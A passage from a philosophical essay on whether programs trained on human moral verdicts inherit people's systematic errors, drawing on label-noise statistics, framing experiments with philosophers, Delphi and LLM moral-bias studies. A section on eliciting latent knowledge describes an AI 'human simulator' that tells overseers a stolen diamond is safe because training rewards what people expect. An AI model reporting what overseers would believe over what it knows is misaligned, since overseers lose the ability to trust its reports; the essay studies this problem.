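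Hume's point does apply to inferences from what people's moral concepts cover to what ought to be done. Suppose researchers have a million verdicts from a group of people and conclude that the concept these people express by "wrong" covers lies to dying patients. This is a claim about the people, and their verdicts can be evidence for it. If the researchers then conclude that a machine ought not to tell such lies, they need another premise that doesn't follow from the verdicts, such as that machines ought to avoid what these people's concept covers.

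The two conclusions are sometimes closer than this suggests. If the people's concept really is the concept of wrongness, and it covers the lie, then the lie was wrong and the nurse ought not to have told it. Anyone who learned the true extension of "wrong" from the data would have learned something about what people ought to do. How far the data could take them depends on how moral words refer:

- If "wrong" works like "water", researchers could study what causes people's verdicts and so discover which property the word refers to, as chemists discovered the nature of water by studying samples. They would still be relying on a theory of reference that the verdicts alone do not imply.
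- If Williams is right, they would also need to know what people have reason to blame each other for. Verdicts are evidence about that only to the extent that people are good judges of it.

Spizzirri considers the reply that there are objective moral facts, which a system could track given rich enough data. He answers that competing theories disagree about what those facts are, and that we would have no way of knowing whether a system had tracked them or only our "biased sample of human behavior". The second worry is serious, but it is about evidence, and Hume's observation does not show that the evidence must always fall short. Spizzirri also objects that designers who assume a moral framework and use data to fill in the details have only moved the gap between is and ought. That is true, but it is true of anyone who acts on information. A thermometer reading doesn't imply that a child ought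 to wear a coat, but a parent who assumes that children ought to be kept warm can still learn from the thermometer when a coat is needed.

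## Does a predictor of moral verdicts copy people's mistakes?

People's moral verdicts may be wrong in regular ways. Someone who knows about a regular error can correct for it, as a parent can with a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high. A program trained on enough verdicts might conceivably learn to make such corrections, but nothing in the usual training pushes it to do so.

### What the training rewards

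Assume that everybody in a population has the same concept of wrongness, and that it gives a definite answer in every case. For a case x, let c(x) be the verdict the concept requires, which is 1 if the act is wrong and 0 if it isn't. Let e(x) be the share of people who give the other verdict. The share who say "wrong", s(x), is then:

$$s(x) = 1 - e(x) \quad \text{if } c(x) = 1$$

$$s(x) = e(x) \quad \text{if } c(x) = 0$$

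A verdict predictor reads a description and gives a number p between 0 and 1. One common scoring rule penalizes it by the square of the distance between p and each person's verdict. If a share s of people say "wrong", the average penalty is:

$$s(1-p)^2 + (1-s)p^2 = (p-s)^2 + s(1-s)$$

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the penalty is lowest when p equals s. Given enough verdicts and a flexible enough program, training therefore moves p towards s, the share of people who say "wrong".

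Researchers can turn this share into a verdict by taking the majority answer. That answer matches c(x) exactly when e(x) is below one half, that is, when most people are right.

A predictor can avoid copying some mistakes. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that if the chance of a mistaken label depends only on the case and always stays below one half, the best yes-or-no classifier for the labels containing mistakes is also the best one for the correct labels. Carelessness often meets these conditions. Someone who answers by tossing a coin is right half the time, so adding coin-tossers to a population that is mostly right brings the error rate closer to one half but never past it.

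The guarantee covers only a cut-off of one half. A description that leaves out whether a patient had asked for the truth can fit both wrong and permissible acts. If a hospital wants to flag any description with more than a 10% chance that the act is wrong, the right cut-off depends on how often people's verdicts are mistaken. By Menon and colleagues' formula, the hospital should flag the description when more than 26% of people say "wrong" if a fifth of verdicts are mistaken, but only when more than 42% do if the error rate is two fifths. The hospital would have to know the error rate, which it can't work out from the share of people who say "wrong".

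### The nurse's lie again

In the invented example with two wordings, the error rates depend on whether the nurse's lie was wrong:

| What the predictor reads | Share who say "wrong" | Majority answer | Error rate if the lie was wrong | Error rate if it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie first | 80% | Wrong | 20% | 80% |
| Motive first | 40% | Not wrong | 60% | 40% |
| A summary without the wording | 60% | Wrong | 40% | 60% |

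If the lie was wrong, the majority answer is right when the description puts the lie first and mistaken when it puts the motive first. Collecting more verdicts on the motive-first wording would help the predictor identify the majority answer more reliably, but it wouldn't correct the mistake. With 100 verdicts, the observed share of people who call the lie wrong would usually fall between about 30% and 50%, so researchers might be unsure which answer most people give. With 10,000 verdicts, it would usually fall between 39% and 41%, leaving little doubt that most people give the mistaken answer.

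Researchers could instead hide the wording by giving the predictor the same short summary of the act each time and training it on the verdicts from both halves of the population. The pooled share who say "wrong" is 60%, so the majority answer is "wrong", which is correct if the lie was wrong. If the lie was not wrong, the predictor now gives an incorrect answer for both wordings instead of one. The 60% also depends on how many people saw each wording. If nine in ten had seen the motive first, the pooled share would be 44% and the majority answer would be "not wrong".

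Deciding what to hide also takes moral knowledge, because the verdicts show that a detail changes what people say but not whether it matters morally. Few people would say that the order of the sentences matters morally. But if the researchers also hid the nurse's motive, they would treat her lie the same as one that a nurse tells to save herself trouble. Whether they should do this depends on whether a person's motive can make her act wrong, which moral philosophers dispute.

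### Eleven judges

A majority can do much better than the people in it. If 11 people judge a case independently and each has a chance q of being right, the chance that at least six of them are right is:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} q^k (1-q)^{11-k}$$

If 11 judges independently choose between two verdicts and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, or about 2% with 101 judges. Taking the majority cancels out scattered mistakes, but with many judges, a mistake that each is likely to make will almost certainly become the majority verdict.

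*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of a wise crowd to Francis Galton, who found in 1907 that a crowd's collective guess at the weight of an ox was accurate. Galton could check the guess against the ox's measured weight. Nobody can make a similar check on whether a panel judging the nurse is in the 70% situation or the 40% one. If her lie was wrong, a panel that reads about her motive first is in the 40% situation, though its members may feel as confident as those of any other panel.

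### Swapping the concept and the mistakes

A short proof shows that verdicts alone cannot reveal where people go wrong, no matter how many are collected or how many different cases they cover.

Take any hypothesis about the concept and the error rates, c and e, and choose any set of cases. Build a rival hypothesis, c′ and e′, that agrees with the original outside the set. Inside the set, let c′ require the opposite verdict from c, and let e′(x) = 1 − e(x). Now work out the share of people who say "wrong" for a case in the set:

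1. If c(x) = 1, the original hypothesis gives a share of 1 − e(x). On the rival, the act is not wrong, so the people who say "wrong" are the mistaken ones, and their share is e′(x) = 1 − e(x).
2. If c(x) = 0, the original gives a share of e(x). On the rival, the act is wrong, so the people who say "wrong" are the ones who get it right, and their share is 1 − e′(x) = e(x).

The shares are the same on both hypotheses, so no number of verdicts can favour one over the other. With a thousand cases there are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to choose the set, and each gives a different account of what people mean. The proof also holds even if people don't answer independently, because the rival hypothesis leaves every recorded answer unchanged and changes only which answers count as mistakes.

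In the nurse's case, the chosen set contains only the motive-first wording. On the original hypothesis, her lie was wrong, so 60% of the people who read that wording were mistaken. On the rival hypothesis, the concept requires the verdict "not wrong" for that wording, so the other 40% were mistaken. The rival concept is *wrong-as-told*, the quus-like concept that Kripke's sceptic would suggest.

When Smith forgets to carry and accepts 28 as the sum of 19 and 19, we face the same choice between saying that he made a mistake and saying that he meant something unusual. The simple dispositional theory avoids this choice by assuming that his error rate is zero in every case. Majority voting assumes only that the error rate is below one half in every case. It allows for individual mistakes but counts any mistake that most people make as correct.

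The proof shows less than Kripke's argument because it allows only verdicts as evidence, while his sceptic allows every fact about a speaker. Researchers can therefore look for other evidence. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) criticizes many methods for handling mistaken labels because they ignore the human processes that produce the mistakes. It treats labelling as a measurement that depends on the item, the person and the circumstances. If psychologists found that the order of a story also distorts judgments they can check, such as how long an event lasted, they would have a reason to count its effect on moral verdicts as a distortion. Someone might also prefer the simpler concept, but that preference doesn't come from the verdicts.

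### Assumptions that help

Statisticians often assume that the error rate is the same for all items with the same correct label. Under this assumption, a moral concept can be learned even where most people are mistaken. Suppose 40% of people call each wrong act "wrong", and 10% call each permissible act "wrong". Majority voting would label every act permissible. But the shares form two clusters, and if people are more likely to say "wrong" of wrong acts than of permissible ones, the 40% cluster contains the wrong acts. This condition holds when the two error rates, here 60% and 10%, add up to less than 100%. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) describes the condition as a weak and standard assumption.

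Such neat clusters are a special case. Even when errors depend only on the correct label, unknown error rates can make it impossible to learn the best classifier, as the paper's title suggests. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) makes the same assumption and still calls the model "fundamentally unidentifiable" without further structure.

The nurse's case breaks the assumption anyway, because the error rate for a single act changes with the wording. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study errors that can vary in this way, and they prove a published relative of the swap. Their proof uses three items. Everybody knows the correct labels of two of them, one positive and one negative, but the third is ambiguous. Their construction covers a range of noise levels, and one choice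 gives these two possibilities for the ambiguous item:

- Its correct label is positive two thirds of the time, and a quarter of the positives come out as negatives.
- Its correct label is positive one third of the time, and a quarter of the negatives come out as positives.

Either way, half the recorded labels are positive. The best answer is "positive" in one possibility and "negative" in the other, but no method can do better than guess which possibility is true. The two clear items don't help, because the errors on them give no information about the errors on the third. This is a reason to worry about learning a moral concept from unambiguous cases, such as those in the commonsense section of ETHICS, and then trusting the predictor on difficult ones.

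Im and Grigas also show that, without further assumptions, training a program to match the mistaken labels is about as good as any more sophisticated method. The worst-case error of every method grows in proportion to the noise. They recommend getting some correct labels from elsewhere or making stronger assumptions about the data. An expert can often supply correct labels for photographs, but an expert's answers about moral cases are further verdicts, and researchers need some reason to think that they contain fewer mistakes.

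### Working out who is reliable

Another approach is to identify which people make the mistakes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which deals with errors in patients' records, shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The method first estimates the correct answers from the observers' reports, then estimates how often each observer departs from those answers. It uses these error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

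It may seem impossible to measure reliability without the truth, but patterns of agreement contain information about it. Three people, Anna, Ben and Carol, judge many cases. Each has a fixed chance of being right, whatever the correct answer is, and their mistakes are independent. If two judges are right with chances p and q, they agree when both are right or both are mistaken, so:

$$2 \times (\text{rate of agreement}) - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

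Anna agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while Ben and Carol agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes Anna and 0.04 for Ben and Carol. The square of Anna's (2p − 1) is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so her (2p − 1) is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, Anna is right 90% of the time and the others 60%. If it is −0.8, she is right 10% of the time and the others 40%.

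These two solutions differ by the same swap, applied to every case at once. To choose between them, researchers have to assume that people are mostly right. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) makes this assumption explicit. Its guarantee requires that the correct label dominate when we average over everyone's pattern of answers. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) finds that researchers need at least 2C − 1 labels for each item, where C is the number of possible labels, so they need at least three when the options are "wrong" and "not wrong". This result doesn't conflict with the swap, because it assumes that the labels for an item are separate draws with error rates fixed by the item's correct label.

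On the favourable solution, knowing who is reliable can overturn a majority. Suppose Anna says "wrong" while Ben and Carol say "not wrong", and that wrong and permissible acts are equally common. The odds that the act was wrong are:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 4$$

So there is an 80% chance that Anna is right and the other two are mistaken.

All this assumes that, for a given correct answer, one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Chu, Ma and Wang (2020), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, found that this assumption often fails. In a collection of labelled photographs, 61.0% of annotators (the people who supply the labels) mistook "street" for "inside city". In a collection of music, 63.6% labelled metal as rock. Chu and colleagues point out that the majority can be wrong when people share mistakes.

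Shared mistakes can also make the method give more weight to the less accurate judges. Suppose five judges assess 100 acts. All five are right about 60 of them, but the wording of the other 40 misleads three judges into the same mistake. The two careful judges are right about all 100 acts. If the method starts from the majority answers, however, it scores the three misled judges as right about all 100 and the careful judges as right about only 60, so it gives the misled judges more weight in the next round. Collecting more acts of the same kind would not correct this error.

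Chu and colleagues respond by modeling a pattern of confusion that all annotators share, alongside each annotator's individual pattern. A second network estimates whether the shared or the individual pattern produced each label. Their method did better than earlier ones in tests, which they could measure because their datasets included correct labels. They acknowledge a difficulty if training fails to separate shared confusions from individual ones. Other models estimate how hard each item is. If such a model includes hard cases that mislead most people, the swap is possible for those cases. If hard cases only make answers more random in the model, it leaves out the shared mistakes that cause the problem.

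People who condemn every lie would look like unreliable annotators if most others tolerate kind lies. They may be making mistakes, seeing something the others miss, or using a different concept, and a low reliability score is consistent with all three. Some labelling tasks, such as judging art, may also have no objective correct answer, as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

### Reporting the truth or simulating a judge

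A predictor might represent internally that an act was wrong and still answer "not wrong", because its training rewards that answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a related gap between what a system has inferred and the answers it gives people.

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a series of actions. A thief might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense take the tampering into account. The designers therefore train another part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using human answers as examples.

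They could end up with either of two reporters. A *direct translator* translates the system's information about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give the same answers when the video shows people what is happening. When the thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

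If the human examples contain mistakes, including mistaken moral verdicts, a simulator that copies them scores better than a truth reporter. Suppose the nurse's lie was wrong, but only 40% of the people who read about her motive first said so. Under the squared rule, a truth reporter that answers 1, for "wrong", receives an average penalty of 0.6, while a simulator that answers 0.4 receives 0.24. Christiano and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects this problem to make such training fail for sufficiently powerful systems, because the best way to predict the labels always includes a model of the person who gives them.

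Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about handling mistakes in the data. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and training an AI critic to point out how that person might be mistaken. Designers could also re-examine the few examples that most affect what the reporter learns. They say an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter. They worry more that training might produce a human simulator even from perfect data, since a simulator would then score as well as an honest reporter.

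These remedies work better in the diamond case than in the nurse case. People can answer simple questions about a vault with very few mistakes, but more than half the answers to the motive-first wording may be mistaken, and the people who gave them may be confident in them. A critic could tell them that the order of the sentences influenced their answers, but this would count as pointing out a mistake only because we already think the order is irrelevant.

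We also have less reason to think that a verdict predictor represents the moral truth. The vault system has to keep track of tampering because tampering changes the picture. A verdict predictor has to keep track of whatever changes people's answers, which includes the order of the sentences but may not include wrongness. It might represent the act and the wording separately and combine them to predict an answer, but the part that ignored the wording might still represent only what people say about the act when it is described neutrally.

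One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since a human simulator may keep answering that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center's later *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers vary but are no closer to the truth.

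*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* searches the network for patterns of activity that indicate the truth even when the output is false. A small classifier called a probe translates these patterns into something people can read. Researchers usually train a probe on questions whose correct answers they know, then test it on other questions. For the nurse's lie, they have only people's verdicts, so a probe trained on those may find the part of the network that predicts what people say.

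## What have experiments with moral verdict data found?

In the invented survey about the nurse, changing the order of two sentences lowered the share of people who condemned her from 80% to 40%. Psychologists have measured shifts of about that size in real verdicts, including those of professional philosophers.

### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. The philosophers may have answered too quickly or been experts on other topics. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested these explanations in a larger study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with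 graduate degrees in other subjects.

Each participant read two cases in random order. One was Switch, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. The other was either Push, in which somebody saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which somebody pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

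They then chose between rescue programs. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. The safe program saves 200 for certain, while the risky one has a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die.

| What the researchers measured | One presentation | The other presentation |
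|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 when it came first | 4.2 when it came second |
| Average rating of Push | 5.5 when it came first | 5.2 when it came second |
| Average rating of Drop | 4.8 when it came first | 4.3 when it came second |
| Participants who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% with Switch first | 45% with Switch second |
| Participants who rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% with Switch first | 70% with Switch second |
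| Philosophers who chose the risky program | 79% with "die" | 32% with "saved" |
| Others who chose the risky program | 83% with "die" | 43% with "saved" |

(The last two rows cover only the first rescue scenario that each participant read.)

Half the participants were told to reflect and to consider other ways of describing each case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the boxcar cases as the other participants did, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Order also had as much effect on philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the two groups'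 increases could be due to chance.

In a 2012 study, the order of the cases also changed philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Support was 62% with one order and 46% with the other. This difference did not reappear in the 2015 study, where support was 59% and 62%. Order therefore seems to affect verdicts on cases more reliably than it affects the principles people endorse.

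Order also affects verdicts on some cases more than others. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argued that order changes only verdicts on acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when an unacceptable act comes immediately before. The 2015 results partly fit this, because ratings of Switch changed the most, but ratings of Push and Drop also changed a little. A survey that always showed Push before Switch would record harsher verdicts on Switch than one that showed Switch alone, and a predictor trained on that survey would learn those harsher verdicts.

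### Which of the answers must be mistaken?

The order of the boxcar cases, like the order of the sentences about the nurse, can't change how the acts compare morally. The researchers assigned the order at random, so the figures for Push and Switch suggest that at least 21% of people would compare the two acts differently depending on which they read about first. All of those people would be mistaken in one of the two orders. This assumes that the ratings reflect what people think, but someone who considers pushing only slightly worse might give both acts a 5.

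The rescue programs produced the biggest shift, but it is harder to say that anybody made a mistake. If the safe program is better, 79% of the philosophers who read "die" chose wrongly, and if the risky program is better, 68% of those who read "saved" did. But both programs save 200 people on average, so they may be equally good. A participant who thought so still had to pick one, and the word "die" could have led her to choose the risky program without her believing anything false.

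Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss another defence of the participants, from David Mandel. Perhaps people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "will die" in the same way, in which case it makes sense to prefer the safe program under the first wording and the risky one under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then have followed the wording just as closely in the second scenario they read. Instead, their choices moved towards those of people who had started with the opposite wording. Experts should also have been less likely to misread the numbers, but they showed the same effect.

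Other differences in the data show only disagreement. Participants rated Push worse than Drop (5.3 versus 4.5 on average), but these are different acts, and some people think that using one's own hands matters morally. Philosophers judged pushing slightly less harshly than the other participants did. If both groups mean the same thing by "morally bad", and there is a fact about how bad pushing is, then at least one group's average is wrong, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

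Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report a preregistered study of five framing effects in moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise, which was described as resulting either in the five being saved or in the fisherman being killed. With the five scenarios combined, the wording affected both groups, and the effects did not differ significantly in size. When the scenarios were analysed separately, the wording clearly affected the philosophers only in a version of the disease problem, while it also affected laypeople in the shark story. The shark result would not be significant after correcting for the five tests, as one of the two researchers conceded in the discussion below their article.

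A commenter there suggested that "killed" may make readers imagine someone who intends to kill. If so, the two groups had different cases in mind, and both could have been right about the case they imagined. The reply was that nothing in the story suggests Carl wants the fisherman dead. That seems right, but it would mean the readers made a different mistake, about what happened in the story. One of the researchers also pointed out that framing effects are a problem even for people who think moral intuitions reveal our commitments rather than moral truths, because the wording may obscure those commitments.

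People also change their answers when nothing about the case has changed. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people which of two patients should get a kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. If they hadn't learned anything new, and one patient had the better claim, some of those answers were mistaken. Such mistakes are probably random, though, so averaging answers would remove most of them.

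### Delphi and its critics

Delphi's 1.7 million training examples included short rules of thumb about behaviour and descriptions of particular acts. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reports that the original paper claimed 93% accuracy, averaged over yes-or-no labels and free-text answers. (*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) gives about 92%.) On the yes-or-no labels alone, the figure was 98.1%, 4.3 points higher than for human annotators.

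The test only counted how often answers matched the recorded labels, so Delphi's result doesn't show that it had become better at morality than the people who taught it. A person taking the test gives her own opinions, including any unusual ones, while a system trained on a million labels learns what people usually say. It can therefore outscore most individuals without correcting any mistake they share.

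Rules of thumb also have exceptions. Researchers later built a companion system, ClarifyDelphi, that asks for more context before a judgment. Fitzgerald takes this as a sign that Delphi's predictions may fail in unusual circumstances. The 2025 journal version of the Delphi paper, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the system more cautiously, as one trained to predict the moral judgments of participants in the United States. It lists limited awareness of other cultures and pervasive biases among Delphi's failures.

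*A Word on Machine Ethics* alleges a category error. It also argues that a system which produces moral judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, even if its makers only want to describe people's morals. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) extended the criticism to other programs that output moral judgments on any text they receive. They recommend that machine ethics concentrate on present and near-future uses, with transparency, democratic values and clear accountability.

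Fitzgerald illustrates the complaint with homework. Delphi would answer "you should do your homework", although its data support only something like "these annotators think doing homework is good". The criticism of the wording is fair, but Delphi's makers could have addressed it by rewording the answers. Talat and colleagues also hold that people form and revise their moral norms through debate and dissent, which a fixed set of labels leaves out. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to find the concept behind the verdicts. When people argue about a case, they show which of their first reactions they are willing to take back, and a data set of only first reactions lacks this evidence.

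### What a few words can do

Fitzgerald tested a smaller predictor, a language model called RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on Moral Stories, one of the collections that went into Delphi. Each item describes a situation, an action and its consequences, together with a social norm. The predictor was almost perfect on the original test items. Fitzgerald then edited items from the first 333 rows of the collection in several ways and had the predictor judge them.

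| What Fitzgerald changed | Items | Should the verdict change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | – | 99.55% |
| The social norm attached to the story | 333 | No | 98.20% |
| Names or genders | 324 | No | 100% |
| Wording, by stating outright that the act was moral or immoral | 227 | No | 77.09% |
| Wording, by hinting at it | 101 | No | 59.41% |
| The facts of the story | 188 | Yes | 51.58% |

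The accuracy of about 77% that the paper highlights applies only to items that openly misdescribed the act, such as one in which Sam "behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". Accuracy on all the biased wordings, including the hints, was 71.65%.

The lowest score in the table, 51.58%, means that the predictor changed its answer about half the time when Fitzgerald edited the facts to flip the correct label. A predictor that ignored every edit would have scored close to zero, so the score probably doesn't reflect guessing. The predictor did worst when the edit replaced an object, getting only 26% of those 23 items right. In one of them, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones, which makes the norm against pressuring people to smoke irrelevant.

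So the predictor often changed its answer when only the wording had changed, and often kept the same answer when the facts had changed. These are mistakes on nearly any view of morality, if Fitzgerald was right about which edits mattered. But this was one person's course project, and he decided the correct labels himself. Some of the hints may have added facts. In one of his examples, "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children" suggests that the person could easily have donated them, while "throwing away children's clothes" does not.

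Nobody asked people to judge the reworded items. Few readers would be persuaded that shooting a man over a parking space is moral, so the predictor was probably wrong about people's verdicts, as well as about morality, on items like that one. But subtler changes in wording do affect people's judgments, as the experiments with philosophers found. If a hint changed most people's verdicts, a perfect verdict predictor would change its answer too, and Fitzgerald's test would count that change as a failure.

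### Answering "no" both ways

Chatbots learn from an enormous amount of text in which people make moral judgments, though they are not strictly verdict predictors. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several chatbots with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The chatbots were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good, and more inclined to recommend doing nothing in dilemmas that set good consequences against moral rules.

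A second, preregistered study found the same preference for inaction and a further bias. According to its preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, while the study's 490 participants did not. For example, a chatbot might answer "no" when a woman asks whether she should report a colleague, and also when she asks whether she should keep quiet. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in the models, but not in people, when the researchers used more natural cases.

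The two biases differ in significance. Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model's frequent recommendations of inaction may simply conflict with utilitarianism, and anyone who calls them a bias takes a side in that dispute. If a model's answers are that the woman should neither report her colleague nor keep quiet, she can't follow them, because she has to do one or the other. The only moral view that supports both answers is that she will act wrongly whatever she does.

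Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from this training rather than from the text the models first learned from. If so, there is a danger that a system will pick up regular mistakes that hardly anybody makes, as well as copying the mistakes people do make.

There is also evidence of copying. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars, which the models may have learned from human writing. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models, like people, were less willing to sacrifice someone when they had to do it in person. This reluctance need not be an error, for the same reason that rating Push worse than Drop need not be.

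Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that a model's moral verdict can depend on whether the options are called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models cannot be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options influenced the results. The labels are irrelevant on any moral view, so some of these verdicts must be wrong, whatever the right answers are.

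Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced, and newer models may not have exactly the same biases. Sensitivity to presentation seems more persistent. RIET Lab tested twelve frontier models on applying a moral principle to a case and attributes a large share of their low scores to the output format and the framing of the task, not to an inability to reason. If the format has such a large effect, a single score is weak evidence of which moral rule, if any, a model is following.

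### Can a learner do better than its labels?

A student can outgrow a careless teacher, and something similar can happen with neural networks. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small, weak model on a task and used its imperfect answers as labels for training a much stronger model. They compared the strong model's accuracy with the weak model's, and with a ceiling, which was the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels:

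$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. In the experiments, the student usually did better than its supervisor. When training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks. The proposed explanation is that the student already has most of the knowledge it needs, and the labels only have to indicate which task to apply it to.

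This works best when the supervisor's mistakes are hard for the student to predict. Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes may be easy to predict for a model trained on a great deal of human writing. For example, a student that has learned to predict harsher verdicts on Switch after Push can reproduce this order effect exactly.

Four of the experiment's 22 language tasks came from ETHICS, a data set of moral verdicts covering justice, duties, virtues and utilitarian comparisons. The labels treated as correct came from people. A student that beat its supervisor on these tasks had therefore got closer to people's verdicts than the small model's errors would suggest. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the student got closer than people do to what is right.

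*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a later method that needs no supervisor. A model searches for a set of labels that are consistent with each other and easy to predict from one another. On tests of mathematics and truthfulness, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. However, the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. For moral cases, the concept *what people would call wrong* might well be more prominent than *wrong*, and its labels would be at least as consistent and predictable.

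Researchers could run a moral version of these experiments without knowing the right answers. They could train a strong model on verdicts that people gave under misleading wordings, with different wordings for different cases, and then check whether the model's answers vary with the wording less than people's do. If so, the model would have avoided learning at least some of the mistakes in its labels, though it could still give the same wrong answer under every wording.

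### From performance to competence

The usual way of testing a model's morals reveals little about such a case. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the subject and found that most test whether models match human judgments.

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues propose a different aim in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A verdict predictor that labelled a theft wrong because the story contained the word "stole" might perform well without being competent.

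UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, describes the tests he and his colleagues have in mind. Models' training data already includes most of the standard moral problems and the commentary on them, so testers need new cases, such as one involving artificial insemination and an unusual family tree. Testers should also present the same case in different wordings and formats, and vary both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, protecting a surprise party usually makes a lie to one's spouse more acceptable, while the day of the week makes no difference.

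In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six models with professional philosophers and with people without special training. On standard moral stories, the models generally did better than the untrained people. When the researchers wrote new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. Models may therefore do well on standard stories in good part because the writers have already picked out what matters.

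These tests are a clear improvement on counting matches. But someone has to decide which details are relevant, and this is easy only where nearly everyone agrees. Nobody will object if a test treats the day of the week as irrelevant. If it treated bodily contact as irrelevant, a model would fail for judging Push more harshly than Drop, a judgment many moral philosophers share. Haas and colleagues recognize that moral norms vary between cultures and, according to UAB Reporter, think that tests may have to vary too. Testers would then have to decide which cultural differences are differences in what is right and which are only differences in what people believe.

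Checking for consistency also cannot find a mistake that people make under every wording. Suppose it is seriously wrong to lie to a dying patient, even to spare him a bad night, but 90% of people approve of the lie regardless of when they read about it in the survey, which day they take the survey, or how long they think. A predictor trained on their verdicts would label the lie acceptable too, pass every test of robustness, and score highly for agreement with people. To find the mistake, researchers would need a reason to think the lie was wrong that didn't come from counting verdicts.

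## Can simplicity separate the concept from the mistakes?

Simplicity might give researchers a reason to think that most people are wrong about some kind of case. Perhaps the concept of wrongness is fairly simple, while people's mistakes in applying it have many different causes, such as slips, prejudices and the way a case is worded. A program that favors simple hypotheses would then learn the concept and leave out the mistakes.

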